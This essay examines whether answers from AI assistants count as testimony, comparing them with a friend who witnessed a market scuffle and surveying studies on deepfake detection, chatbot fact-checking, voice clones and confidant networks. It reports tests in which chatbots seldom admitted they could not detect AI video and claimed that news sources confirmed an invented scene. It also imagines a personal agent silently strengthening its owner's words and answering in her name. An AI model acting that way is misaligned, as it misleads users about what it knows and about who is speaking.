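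Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that when a user corrects a chatbot that has no memory between conversations, the correction lasts only until the conversation ends. The model stays the same, so the next person may get the same mistake. A stored memory can preserve the correction, but only for conversations that load it. Ruth, by contrast, would presumably stop repeating her mistake to anyone once she realised she was wrong.

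Still, the premise is too strong. Nobody can question Hume now, and a reader cannot question the author of an unsigned encyclopedia entry. Yet Coady counts such documents as testimony, and even maps and road signs can qualify. The encyclopedia's reader does know that a person wrote the entry and that an editor could have sent it back. A better premise would therefore require only that somebody, at some point, was open to challenge about the particular claim. An assistant's answer meets this requirement if the assistant took its account from a witness's post, but not if it filled a gap with a likely story.

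### The assurance view

The premise about responsibility has the most developed theory behind it. In 2005 the philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman each defended a version of what is now called the assurance view. They hold that a speaker who tells someone something not only supplies evidence but also gives her word that it is true and invites the listener to take her word for it.

Moran uses an example from Paul Grice in which a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would be equally good evidence if Mr X had found it in the street. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing gives Mr X no reason to believe anything unless he recognises that the man is using it to tell him something. Moran thinks speech works like the drawing, because its value as a reason for belief depends on the speaker freely taking responsibility for it. This also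 explains why Ruth would be hurt if Owen told her he planned to consult her report as he would a barometer.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply a similar idea to AI. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means committing oneself to it and taking on a duty to justify it. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to run, so the child has said the words without making the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody can hold a machine responsible, since it makes no sense to punish one or to imagine its remorse. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" give people no reason to believe anything unless at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

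That conclusion goes too far. A tree's rings give a forester a reason to believe that the tree is eighty years old, even though nobody vouches for the rings. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the forester takes responsibility for the inference, but then Owen can take responsibility for what he infers from his assistant's answer. Their argument is more convincing as a reason to deny that the answer is testimony than to deny that it is evidence.

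Wheeler questions whether responsibility and testimony are linked at all. If Jim steals a diamond and Jill buys it without asking questions, both do wrong, but they break different rules. Similarly, Wheeler argues, rules for asserting bind the speaker and rules for believing bind the listener, and only the rules for believing determine whether the listener's belief is justified. A machine could then offer testimony even though nobody can blame it. Moran and Hinchman would reject the comparison because they think the speaker's commitment is part of the listener's reason to believe.

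In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue for a more practical test: to assert things, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Engineers can bring it at least closer by training it further to stick to the facts, but the second requirement is harder to meet. Owen can mark the answer as bad or cancel his subscription. Cancelling costs the company money, but it isn't obvious that either action penalizes the assistant.

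### The company as the speaker

If somebody has to take responsibility, the company that made the assistant is an obvious candidate. People often look past a machine to the humans behind it. Gloria Origgi, whom Freiman cites, says that someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

What some talking machines say can be treated as their designers' testimony. A caller to a call centre may hear from a recording that she is third in the queue, when the designers picked that number to keep her from hanging up. An engineer who develops such systems described this practice to Freiman and Miller. The designers chose the message and wanted callers to believe it, so it is natural to say that they lied.

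But nobody at an AI company decided to tell Owen anything about a market warden. Freiman and Miller use two examples to explain how the philosopher Sanford Goldberg sees the difference. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for it in general, but not for the reading of 38.2°C. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says it is, she vouches for that specific claim.

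The press officer's announcement that the market video was fake is the council's testimony, even though the officer was not at the market and may privately doubt the statement. Someone with authority approved it, and the council will have to answer for it. An AI assistant is more like a spokesperson whom nobody has briefed and whose employer warns the public that he makes mistakes. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy leaves no one taking responsibility for what it says. The remaining options are to say that chatbots do not really speak, or to broaden the notion of responsibility until it covers them. A company could also guarantee certain answers, which would bring it closer to the council's position.

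### The chatbot as a thermometer

Perhaps a chatbot's answer has no speaker behind it. On the instrument view, a chatbot is like a thermometer or a fuel gauge, neither of which testifies. According to Goldberg, someone who relies on an instrument is only as justified as his own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or what he knows about the manufacturer.

Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist, calls the speech of machines "fake testimony". Her abstract for a talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applies the phrase to Siri, Alexa, satnav voices and ChatGPT, which do what their makers want by mimicking intentional communication. In the talk she asked whether this difference in kind from human testimony also changes how people learn from machines, and in 2025 she published an article on the contrasts between human and AI testimony. Writing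 about airport announcements in 2015, she had held that a traveller who discovers that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe the departure time, because the announcement still relays something that is known.

Philosophers often point out, as the blog post *The Space of Reasons* does, that a parrot trained to say "it's raining" when it rains asserts nothing. But suppose an expert on fungi has trained a parrot to say "poisonous" whenever it sees a death cap. The parrot still asserts nothing, but a forager who knew about the training would be foolish to eat the mushroom. The parrot is worth listening to because the expert could tell which mushrooms were poisonous and corrected the parrot until it was right.

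Nobody trained the assistant on the market scuffle in this way. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature and the parrot's squawk depends on the mushroom, but the assistant's account of last Saturday's scuffle depends on web pages. If the assistant is an instrument, it measures what people have posted about the scuffle, and only indirectly what happened.

A chatbot is also a strange instrument to read. Unlike a thermometer, which gives a number on a single scale, it produces fluent sentences about anything, in much the same tone whether or not it has good information. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

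### Inheriting other people's testimony

Reynolds's view fits these facts better than either extreme. A language model learns from a vast written record of people reporting, measuring, arguing and correcting one another. In Reynolds's account, it inherits the products of that practice without gaining a participant's standing, since it neither trusts anyone as a listener nor takes responsibility as a speaker.

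What a model inherits from its training text can be valuable. Chemists have spent a long time correcting one another about boiling points, so a model that learned from their writing will probably get boiling points right, even though it has never measured one. But a model can learn just as thoroughly from propaganda, which propagandists have corrected according to what persuades people. Reynolds also expects models to preserve the general patterns of a subject better than its exact quotations, author lists and reference numbers, which a reader would need to check a model's answer.

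Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might produce it with a calibrated test, or a model might produce it because numbers like that usually appear in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the laboratory would have reported a different figure if the sample had contained a different amount of lead. The scuffle is too recent for any inherited correction to apply to it directly, so the assistant's answer depends entirely on what its search finds.

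Freiman thinks the existing concept of testimony is too human-centred for AI and proposes adding a second concept, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states a claim or lets the listener infer one, if an AI generated and delivered it with no human directly involved, and if receiving it feels much like receiving testimony from a person. Questions about intention, trust and responsibility are then about the many people behind the system. Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility among them, which is also a problem for the company-as-speaker view.

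In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much. He imagines a student who has several chatbots each write an essay on the fall of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realizes that a chatbot wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. This looks like a clear case of learning from AI output, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because a human chose the essay.

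Bell prefers to treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are, and see how far the comparison goes. For example, someone choosing between two chatbots can ask how often each has been right, whether others agree, and what biases each might have, as they would with two experts. He argues that the comparison is legitimate as long as the similarities are the ones that matter to the question and no known difference undermines it. This advice is sensible for questions about accuracy but less useful for questions about assurance, because Bell lists sincerity and the capacity to be a proper target of resentment among the differences between AI systems and humans.

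### When a friend reads out the answer

Suppose another friend, Dele, who was at work on Saturday, rings Owen and reads out the assistant's account from his own phone. If he starts with "It says here", he is testifying only to what is on his screen.

Freiman and Miller describe a similar case, inspired by a 1971 film. Constable Azoulay, on patrol, asks a paperboy how his wife Betty is. The paperboy asks a woman, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. The answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way. If the constable objects that Betty was ill in bed that morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on what he was told. He is responsible for relaying the message accurately, not for whether Betty is well. Freiman and Miller use the case to show that people, too, sometimes work as instruments for transmitting information.

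If Dele drops the "It says here" and just says that the seller pushed first, he vouches for the claim himself. Owen now has a person's testimony, but he is worse off than before, because he will probably think that Dele saw the scuffle or talked to someone who did. The forum essay objects mainly to this practice. Its author argues that someone who hasn't checked a surprising piece of AI text doesn't know enough to share it, and that someone who has checked it could write something better.

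### What depends on the answer

Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, so for them it matters very little whether the assistant testifies. If Owen asks when the chemist closes and the assistant takes the time from the chemist's own website, he can know the closing time whether or not the answer counts as testimony. Calling the story about the market testimony doesn't give him knowledge if the story is a guess. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible ordinary testifier. Both can be true if being an expert mostly requires being right and testifying requires something more.

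Even for anti-reductionists, who presume in favour of testimony, counting the assistant's answers as testimony would not by itself give Owen any more right to believe them by default. Reid's presumption rests on people's natural truthfulness. To extend it to machines, an anti-reductionist would need some comparable fact about them, such as a training method that reliably favours true answers.

On the assurance view, Owen can take Ruth's word about the crate, but he has to assess the assistant's answer as evidence, even when it is right, because the assistant has not given him its word.

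Ruth's promise may make little difference to what Owen knows. Lackey points out that people can learn from conversations they overhear. If Owen had overheard Ruth describing the scuffle to her sister, she would have promised him nothing, but he would have learned just as much. The promise makes more difference to what Ruth owes him. If she invented her story, he can demand an explanation and she ought to give him one. If the assistant's story turns out to be false, he can stop using the assistant, but nobody has broken a promise to him.

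## Who can still vouch for an event: eyewitnesses, cloned voices and AI fact-checking

Ruth is the only one of Owen's sources who was at the market. She is a witness, someone who perceived the event. Dele, who read the assistant's answer over the phone, is a relayer, someone who passes on what other people recorded or said.

A friend can give both eyewitness testimony and hearsay in one conversation. When Ruth says the two men were tugging at a crate, she is reporting what she saw. If she adds that the warden has a temper, she may only be repeating what the stallholders say. Owen can easily miss the change, so it is worth asking her whether she saw something herself or heard it from someone else.

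An AI advisor normally relays what people have posted, so when recordings become weaker evidence, its answers do too. If the market video has a likelihood ratio of only 5, an answer based entirely on the video cannot favour the shove by more than five to one, however confident it sounds. This limit doesn't apply to Ruth's account, because she saw what happened herself.

Relaying information also adds errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, even when they were given the source document. People also make errors when they pass on information, but there is no published error rate for Dele.

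### Assistants with cameras

Some assistants can now take in live video from a phone or glasses. If Ruth had been wearing such glasses on Saturday, her assistant's description would have depended on what the two men did rather than on what people posted afterwards. Whether or not the assistant perceived anything, for Owen's purposes it would be close to a witness, much like the bank camera whose photographs a court accepted.

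But Owen was not wearing the glasses. Ruth would send him a file or a few sentences, and he would have to trust that nobody had altered them, perhaps with a provenance label to help him. An assistant with a camera is therefore most useful to the person wearing it, who knows that it was on and pointing the right way. Everyone else gets another recording and a description that may be wrong.

### Judging a clip by looking at it

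Owen could upload the market video and ask his assistant whether it is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Analysts used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos of false claims, and removed the watermarks with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed on 38 of its 40 answers, ChatGPT on 37 and Gemini on 31.

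When the watermarks were still visible, Gemini identified every fake, while ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. Grok attributed one watermarked video to "Sora News", which does not exist.

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which penalizes a chatbot for saying that it cannot detect AI-generated content. But the chatbots disclosed this limitation in only 2.5% to 13% of tests. ChatGPT and Gemini told the testers that news sources confirmed, or were consistent with, an invented scene in which an immigration agent arrested a six-year-old. An OpenAI spokesman agreed that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but did not explain why it seldom tells users this.

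All 20 videos were fake, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored 100%. A larger test avoids this problem by including real videos. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and used nine video generators to make about 16,000 fakes from the clips' opening frames. They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real clips and the share of fakes that a model identifies correctly, so guessing earns 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 63%. GPT-5.5 barely beat guessing because it called almost everything real and caught fewer than 5% of the fakes.

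Owen would probably do no better by looking closely himself. The human reviewers in the same study recognised 53% of the fakes from generators whose makers keep the code private, and only 41% of those from one of these, Seedance 2.0.

Sharing a video makes it even harder to detect as fake. When Liang and colleagues simulated how sharing on social media alters a file, specially trained detectors went from catching 46% of fakes to catching 1.4%. The market video had been shared in several group chats before Owen saw it.

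### Checking a claim against what others have reported

Chatbots do much better when the question is about a public event and they can search the web. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, the testers asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

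On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a falsehood wholly unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links. NPR did not count an answer as a debunking if it repeated the false story and only later expressed doubt. That strict standard seems right to me for readers who stop after the first paragraph, but it produces a higher failure rate than counting only outright falsehoods would.

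Tests on ordinary news gave similar results. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from each day's BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best four got more than 90% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. The best systems' accuracy dropped by 11% to 13% when they had to answer without options. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

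Small false premises caused much more trouble. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a false detail. So Owen would do better to ask what happened at the market on Saturday than why the warden shoved the fruit seller.

Checking a claim is easier than authenticating a clip because a real event leaves traces in many places, and a faker usually controls only one of them. If someone blames Ukraine for shelling a monastery, fact-checkers can compare the story with accounts from local witnesses, other people's photographs and the work of reporters from several countries. One or two good reports may be enough to refute it. A person examining a single clip has only the file, and a faker may have made everything in it. The faker can also keep generating new versions until one looks right.

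*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 222 doctored videos, made for the study, that leading models could not expose by sight. The models could search the web for related footage and had to list what was false. When a video was spliced together from several real ones, GPT-5.5 found 82% to 99% of the false points, because it could look for the originals and compare. When AI had been used to swap a face, insert a scene or change an object, it found only 11% to 17%. Models often noticed the added material but mistook it for footage from another real video.

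People found these cases hard too. Three researchers with video-editing experience, who were also allowed to search, found 57.5% of the false points in a sample of the videos, while GPT-5.5 found 61% across the full set.

Search can improve the evidence an AI model gives for a verdict more than the verdict's accuracy. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the situation in a picture was factual, regardless of who or what made the picture. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 76% from the picture alone and only 78% with search and other tools, but the share of its answers that gave sufficient evidence rose from about 4% to 50%, which helps users who are willing to read the evidence.

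Owen's assistant suggested that somebody had trimmed the start of the market video, a trick that Yu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 found 73% of the false points when an editor cut crucial parts out of a single video, and 55% when the editor rearranged events to reverse cause and effect. But those editors worked from footage publicly available online. If nobody has posted a longer version of the market video, the assistant has nothing to compare it with, so its suggestion is a guess.

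### When nobody has checked yet

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims the charity was investigating, just before it published its own findings. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and mistakes like this help people who want to dismiss real recordings.

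Full Fact reports 39 errors but not the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI objected that the charity had used the developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

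The objections are partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. But Google's retest is less impressive than it sounds, because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. By then, Gemini could probably find the charity's own articles on many of the claims. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model had earlier accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, then changed their answers once the fact-check was online.

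An AI assistant that relays other people's fact-checks can do little until somebody has checked the event. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The market scuffle fits that description. Owen's assistant can find the council's denial, the family's accusation and a lot of comments, and no national fact-checker is likely to investigate. Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests and may be better at reading video, but they still cannot find a report that nobody has written. For small local events, a friend who was there may be the best source Owen can get.

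### What a witness can get wrong

Ruth may still be mistaken. Psychologists have found that people rebuild a memory from partial traces each time they recall it, and that later information can get mixed in. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes. Viewers who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave higher speeds than those asked the same question with the word "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to remember broken glass that the film had not shown.

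An AI system can introduce suggestions of this kind while helping a witness write a statement. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent shop robbery once, then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help fifteen minutes later. About half used the ordinary chatbot. The others used a version with instructions from a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, which told it to ask open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoid leading ones, such as whether it was red.

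An hour later both groups took a 50-question test on what the video had shown. Each group averaged about 24 correct answers, a low score for people who had known to pay attention and had seen the event that same day. The remaining answers were not all false memories, because participants could answer "unsure".

People who used the ordinary chatbot also judged the intruder more harshly. Within that group, those who felt they understood the event more clearly thought GPT-4's output was more accurate. In the group with the interview protocol, those who felt they understood the event clearly tended to remember more of it.

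With 28 participants and many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. The study also had no group that wrote without AI, so it cannot show whether the chatbot damaged anyone's memory. A 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, described by Zhou and colleagues, provides better evidence of harm. Chan's team simulated witness interviews and found that a generative chatbot produced more false memories than a survey, a simpler chatbot or no interview, and that some of the errors persisted.

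Some of Zhou's participants submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4. A police officer who read one could not easily tell which details came from the witness. If Ruth asks an assistant to tidy up her account, she may pass on some of its guesses without noticing. Owen should ring her early, preferably before she has watched the video many times, and ask what she saw and what she could not see, rather than whether the warden pushed anyone.

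### Is that Ruth on the phone?

Owen heard Ruth's account over the phone, and software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with the same commercial service that the magician used. About 300 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that some of the voices were artificial, just as someone answering the phone would not. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about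 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

Researchers have found that AI-generated faces can strike people as more human than real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect with voices and did not find it. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* gives a security company's figure that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. That figure is hard to reconcile with the experiments unless it counts only people who are almost always right, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

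*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and larger study, better shows how much a familiar-sounding voice proves. It collected nearly 125,000 judgments on recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners thought two different real recordings of one speaker came from the same person 69% of the time. The figure was 59% when the second recording was a clone, and 26% for two different people of similar background, sex and age.

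A matching voice therefore helps rule out an ordinary impostor but does much less to rule out a clone. If Owen thought a caller was equally likely to be Ruth or a fraudster using a clone of her voice, a likelihood ratio of 69 to 59 would raise his confidence that it was Ruth from 50% to only about 54%.

Owen might do better than that, since he has known Ruth's voice for years. Tang and Groh's listeners did not correctly name the speaker in nearly four-fifths of the trials, and earlier research they cite found that people match familiar voices better. Neither study tested clones of the listeners' own friends.

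In any case, Owen would rarely start by assuming that a call in Ruth's voice is as likely to be fake as real. Hardly anyone has a reason to clone her voice to lie about a crate of fruit, but a fraudster has an obvious reason to clone it and say that she has lost her purse and needs £500 within the hour. Owen can believe most calls in her voice and be suspicious when the caller asks for money, passwords or secrecy.

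### Messages that a friend did not write

Even a message from Ruth's real account may not be her own. Personal agents such as OpenAI's dots can send email through accounts that their owners connect. If Ruth dictates a few words about the crate and her agent turns them into a message, she is still the witness as long as she reads it before it is sent. But she might not notice that the agent has changed "I think he lost his grip" to "I clearly saw him lose his grip", which is a large difference to Owen.

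The problem is worse if the agent replies on its own. Owen might ask how close Ruth was standing, and the agent might work out an answer from her calendar and earlier messages. He would think he was questioning a witness when he was questioning a relayer, and Ruth would not have vouched for anything in the reply. People already sometimes doubt that a human chat partner is human, and agents that write in their owners' names give them more reason to doubt it. Ruth could prevent most of this by having her agent sign its messages as itself.

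### Calling back, agreed passwords and meeting in person

The easiest precaution is for Owen to hang up and call Ruth on the number already in his phone, not one the caller gives him. A fraudster can clone her voice and fake the number on Owen's screen, but would not normally receive a call that Owen makes to her. Calling back fails if someone has stolen Ruth's phone or persuaded her phone company to transfer her number, but either takes more work than copying her voice. Owen can also call Ruth to check whether she wrote a suspicious email.

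An agreed password works even when Ruth has to ring from a stranger's phone. A recording of her voice does not contain the word, so a fraudster who has only cloned her voice cannot give it. Ruth and Owen should choose it face to face, because anyone who gets into the account, and perhaps Ruth's own agent, could read a password sent by text. They should also replace it after any call on which somebody might have overheard it. The main drawback is that people forget passwords, especially in an emergency, and Owen might then refuse to help the real Ruth. He could instead ask about a shared memory, which needs no preparation, but a fraudster may find the answer in old messages and photographs.

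Meeting in person is the most secure of these methods, but the least practical when a friend lives abroad or a call comes at midnight. If Owen meets Ruth, he can be sure that she is answering him herself, not through an agent. Meeting won't improve her memory, but if they meet at the market, Owen can stand where she stood, two stalls away, and check whether anyone there has a clear view of the crate.

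## The small circle of trusted people as network research measures it

Owen can ring Ruth back only because he has someone he trusts to ring. Sociologists have studied for about forty years how many such people the average person has, and economists have modelled how friendships can make it safe to take somebody's word. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, but it suggests which of the things a friend does an AI advisor could take over.

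### Asking people to name their confidants

Sociologists call a survey question that asks people to list members of their social network a "name generator". The best known comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Since 1985 its interviewers have sometimes asked people to look back over the last six months and say "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" Interviewers prompt anyone who gives fewer than five names for more. The people named form the respondent's core discussion network. The interviewer then asks about them, including how the respondent knows them and whether they know one another.

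Ronald Burt, the sociologist who proposed the question, wanted it to ask about "important personal matters". *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research* (Marsden, Fekete and Baum, 2019) reports that the survey's board removed the word "personal", which left respondents to decide what was important. When researchers later asked people what they had discussed, they mostly named health, money, children and work, but some mentioned zombie movies and the cloning of headless frogs.

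### Did Americans lose their confidants?

The survey's most famous result comes from McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006). *Social Isolation in America* compared the answers from 1985 and 2004. The average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, the most common number fell from three to zero, and the share of people who named nobody rose from 10% to 24.6%. People had lost some confidants within their families and more outside them.

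Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the change was almost certainly an error in the data. He could think of nothing in American life that had changed enough in nineteen years to explain it, and other survey answers contradicted it. In 2002, interviewers for the same survey asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough to discuss personal or important problems with. Only 5% had no one, even though the question left out co-workers and family at home. In 2004, 80% of the people who named no confidant said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives. Nearly 15% of people who belonged to four or more kinds of organisation named nobody that year, a strange rise from under 3% in 1987.

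By then the survey's staff had found 41 interviews from 2004 in which someone had recorded a missing answer as a zero. Correcting them made little difference, and the share of respondents who named nobody still rose from about 8% to 23%. In *Reply to Fischer*, McPherson and colleagues accepted that the 2004 data contained too many zeros, but they did not accept that networks had stayed the same size.

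Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin offered a more specific explanation in 2013, when they found that the people with no confidants in 2004 were concentrated among the respondents of particular interviewers. Those interviewers may have recorded no names so they could skip the follow-up questions about them, but this is a guess because nobody watched the interviews.

Tiredness may have mattered too. In 2004 the question about confidants came near the end of a long interview, just after a demanding set of questions about organisations. Marsden tested the effect of the question's position in the 2010 survey. When interviewers asked it halfway through, as in 1985, about 5% of people named nobody and the average was 2.5 names. When they asked it near the end, more than 20% named nobody and the average was 2.1.

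The 2004 interviews also took place during a bitter presidential election. In *Important Matters in Political Context*, Lee and Bearman (2017) found that the number of people respondents named fell sharply around the first televised debate. They think the debate led people to take "important matters" to mean politics, which many people discuss with hardly anyone. In *Political isolation in America*, Lee and Bearman (2020) studied 1,055 Americans during the 2016 election and found the smallest networks on record, probably for the same reason.

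Later surveys do not show a return to the 1985 average of 2.94 names. *Core Networks, Social Isolation, and New Media*, based on a 2008 survey, found no increase in isolation since 1985 but smaller networks with fewer people from outside the family. In *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America* (2023), the average was 1.38 names in 2016 and about 1.6 in the later phases of the pandemic, when roughly 16% of people named nobody. These two averages count at most five names per person, so they are not directly comparable with the 1985 figure.

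The evidence therefore does not support the claim that isolation nearly tripled. A smaller decline in the number of confidants is plausible, but some of it may reflect changes in what people consider important. Older people do not seem to have especially few confidants. *Social ties in old age* analyses a survey of several countries in which men named an average of 2.4 confidants and women 2.8. *Boundaries, Structure, and Turnover* (Compernolle and Goldman, 2024) reports averages of three to four among older Americans.

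### Dunbar's layers

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks the circle is so small because limits on time and mental capacity sort people's relationships into layers of about 5, 15, 50 and 150. The five are the people someone turns to in serious trouble. The fifteen add about ten others whom the person contacts at least monthly, and the 150 are everyone the person keeps up a real relationship with.

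The figure of 150 originally came from research on monkeys and apes. In the early 1990s Dunbar noticed that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extending the trend to the human brain, he predicted a group size of about 148, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 231. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the calculation with newer data and other statistical methods. Their average estimates ranged from 16 to 109. The confidence intervals ran from 4 to 520 with one method and from 2 to 336 with another, so they concluded that naming a single number was futile. Dunbar rejects their analysis.

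This criticism weakens the case for the inner layers much less, because the evidence for them comes from studies of whom people contact and how often. But the size of a layer depends on whether the researcher draws the line at monthly or weekly contact, and it varies a lot from person to person. When General Social Survey interviewers asked in 2006 about "people that you trust", the answers implied a median of 17 people, with the middle half of respondents between 10 and 26. That is close to Dunbar's fifteen, but it would also fit many other numbers.

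### Why people confide in those who are not important to them

Researchers long assumed that the people named in these surveys were the ones closest to the respondent. Small (2013), in *Weak ties and the core discussion network*, tested this with an online survey of about 2,000 Americans. Half of them answered the standard question about whom they discuss important matters with, then listed up to five relatives and five other people who were important to them. About 45% of the discussion partners they named were on neither list. The average respondent named 1.7 discussion partners and 4.2 important people, so respondents had plenty of important people they could have named as discussion partners but didn't.

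Small asked respondents who was important to them rather than who was close. He argues that this makes his estimate conservative, since anyone close to a person is very likely to be important too. A bigger limitation is that his respondents were online volunteers. He matched them to the American population on several characteristics, but people who join survey panels may still have unusual social lives.

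The other half of the sample described the last time they had discussed something important and explained why they had chosen that person. They said the person was good to talk to about anything in 45% of cases, knew about the topic in 20%, and happened to be available in 15%. When they gave knowledge or availability as the reason, 59% of the partners were people they did not consider important.

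Small cites research on elderly women who talked with other customers at their hair salon, whom they otherwise hardly knew, about losing their hair to cancer treatment. In earlier work, he had found that mothers discussed their children with other mothers at a childcare centre, largely because they kept meeting there.

People may also choose a distant confidant because those closest to them are too involved. Someone thinking of leaving a job may not want to raise it with a husband who depends on the salary. In a 2017 book based on interviews with graduate students, Small describes people who kept their worries from family and close friends for similar reasons. In a follow-up survey for *The avoidance of strong ties* (2024), he and two colleagues found that American adults with personal difficulties were as likely to avoid close friends and family as to talk to them. They avoided particular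 subjects with particular people, rather than avoiding one relative or one subject entirely, and most had not consciously decided to avoid anyone. The same woman might discuss her health with her sister and her marriage with a colleague.

These confidants also change quickly. When Small and other colleagues questioned new graduate students three times at six-month intervals, well over half of the confidants they named changed. In a Dutch study, only about 30% of the people whom respondents had named for important discussions or practical help were named again seven years later. Yet a brief conversation can be part of a lasting relationship. Brashears (2014), in *'Trivial' Topics and Rich Ties*, found that whether people could expect support from a discussion partner depended on who the partner was, not on what they had talked about.

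### Confiding, asking advice and believing a report

Owen might confide in Ruth about his debts, ask her whether he should change jobs, and believe her account of the scuffle. To confide in her, he needs her to be discreet and perhaps kind, but she doesn't have to know about money. To take her advice, he needs her to have good judgement and understand his situation, although he can also judge her reasons for himself. To believe her account, he needs her to have seen what happened and to be telling the truth, and she gives him no reasons to examine. Owen could confide in a brother who keeps secrets but exaggerates his stories, though he couldn't rely on that brother's account of an event.

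Some surveys ask about advisors and confidants separately. *Different Discussion Partners and Their Effect on Depression among Older Adults* draws on a 2015 survey of the San Francisco Bay Area that had separate questions about whom people asked for advice on important decisions, whom they confided in and who gave them practical help. The answers to such questions can overlap only partly. In a study of people who had recently begun mental health treatment, patients discussed their health with about two-thirds of the people with whom they discussed important matters.

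None of these questions measures whose account of an event a person would believe. The small circle of people whose word Owen accepts probably overlaps with his core discussion network, but nobody has measured by how much. The circle may include a doctor who has never heard a secret and exclude the stranger at the hair salon who hears many.

### Shared friends and gossip

Ruth and Owen have friends in common, which gives her another reason to be honest with him. If he discovers that she lied about the market, Dele will probably hear of it. Sociologists say a network has high "closure" when a person's friends also know one another. Most people's confidants form networks like this. In the 1985 survey, the confidants were all especially close to each other in 22% of networks, and all strangers to each other in only 5%.

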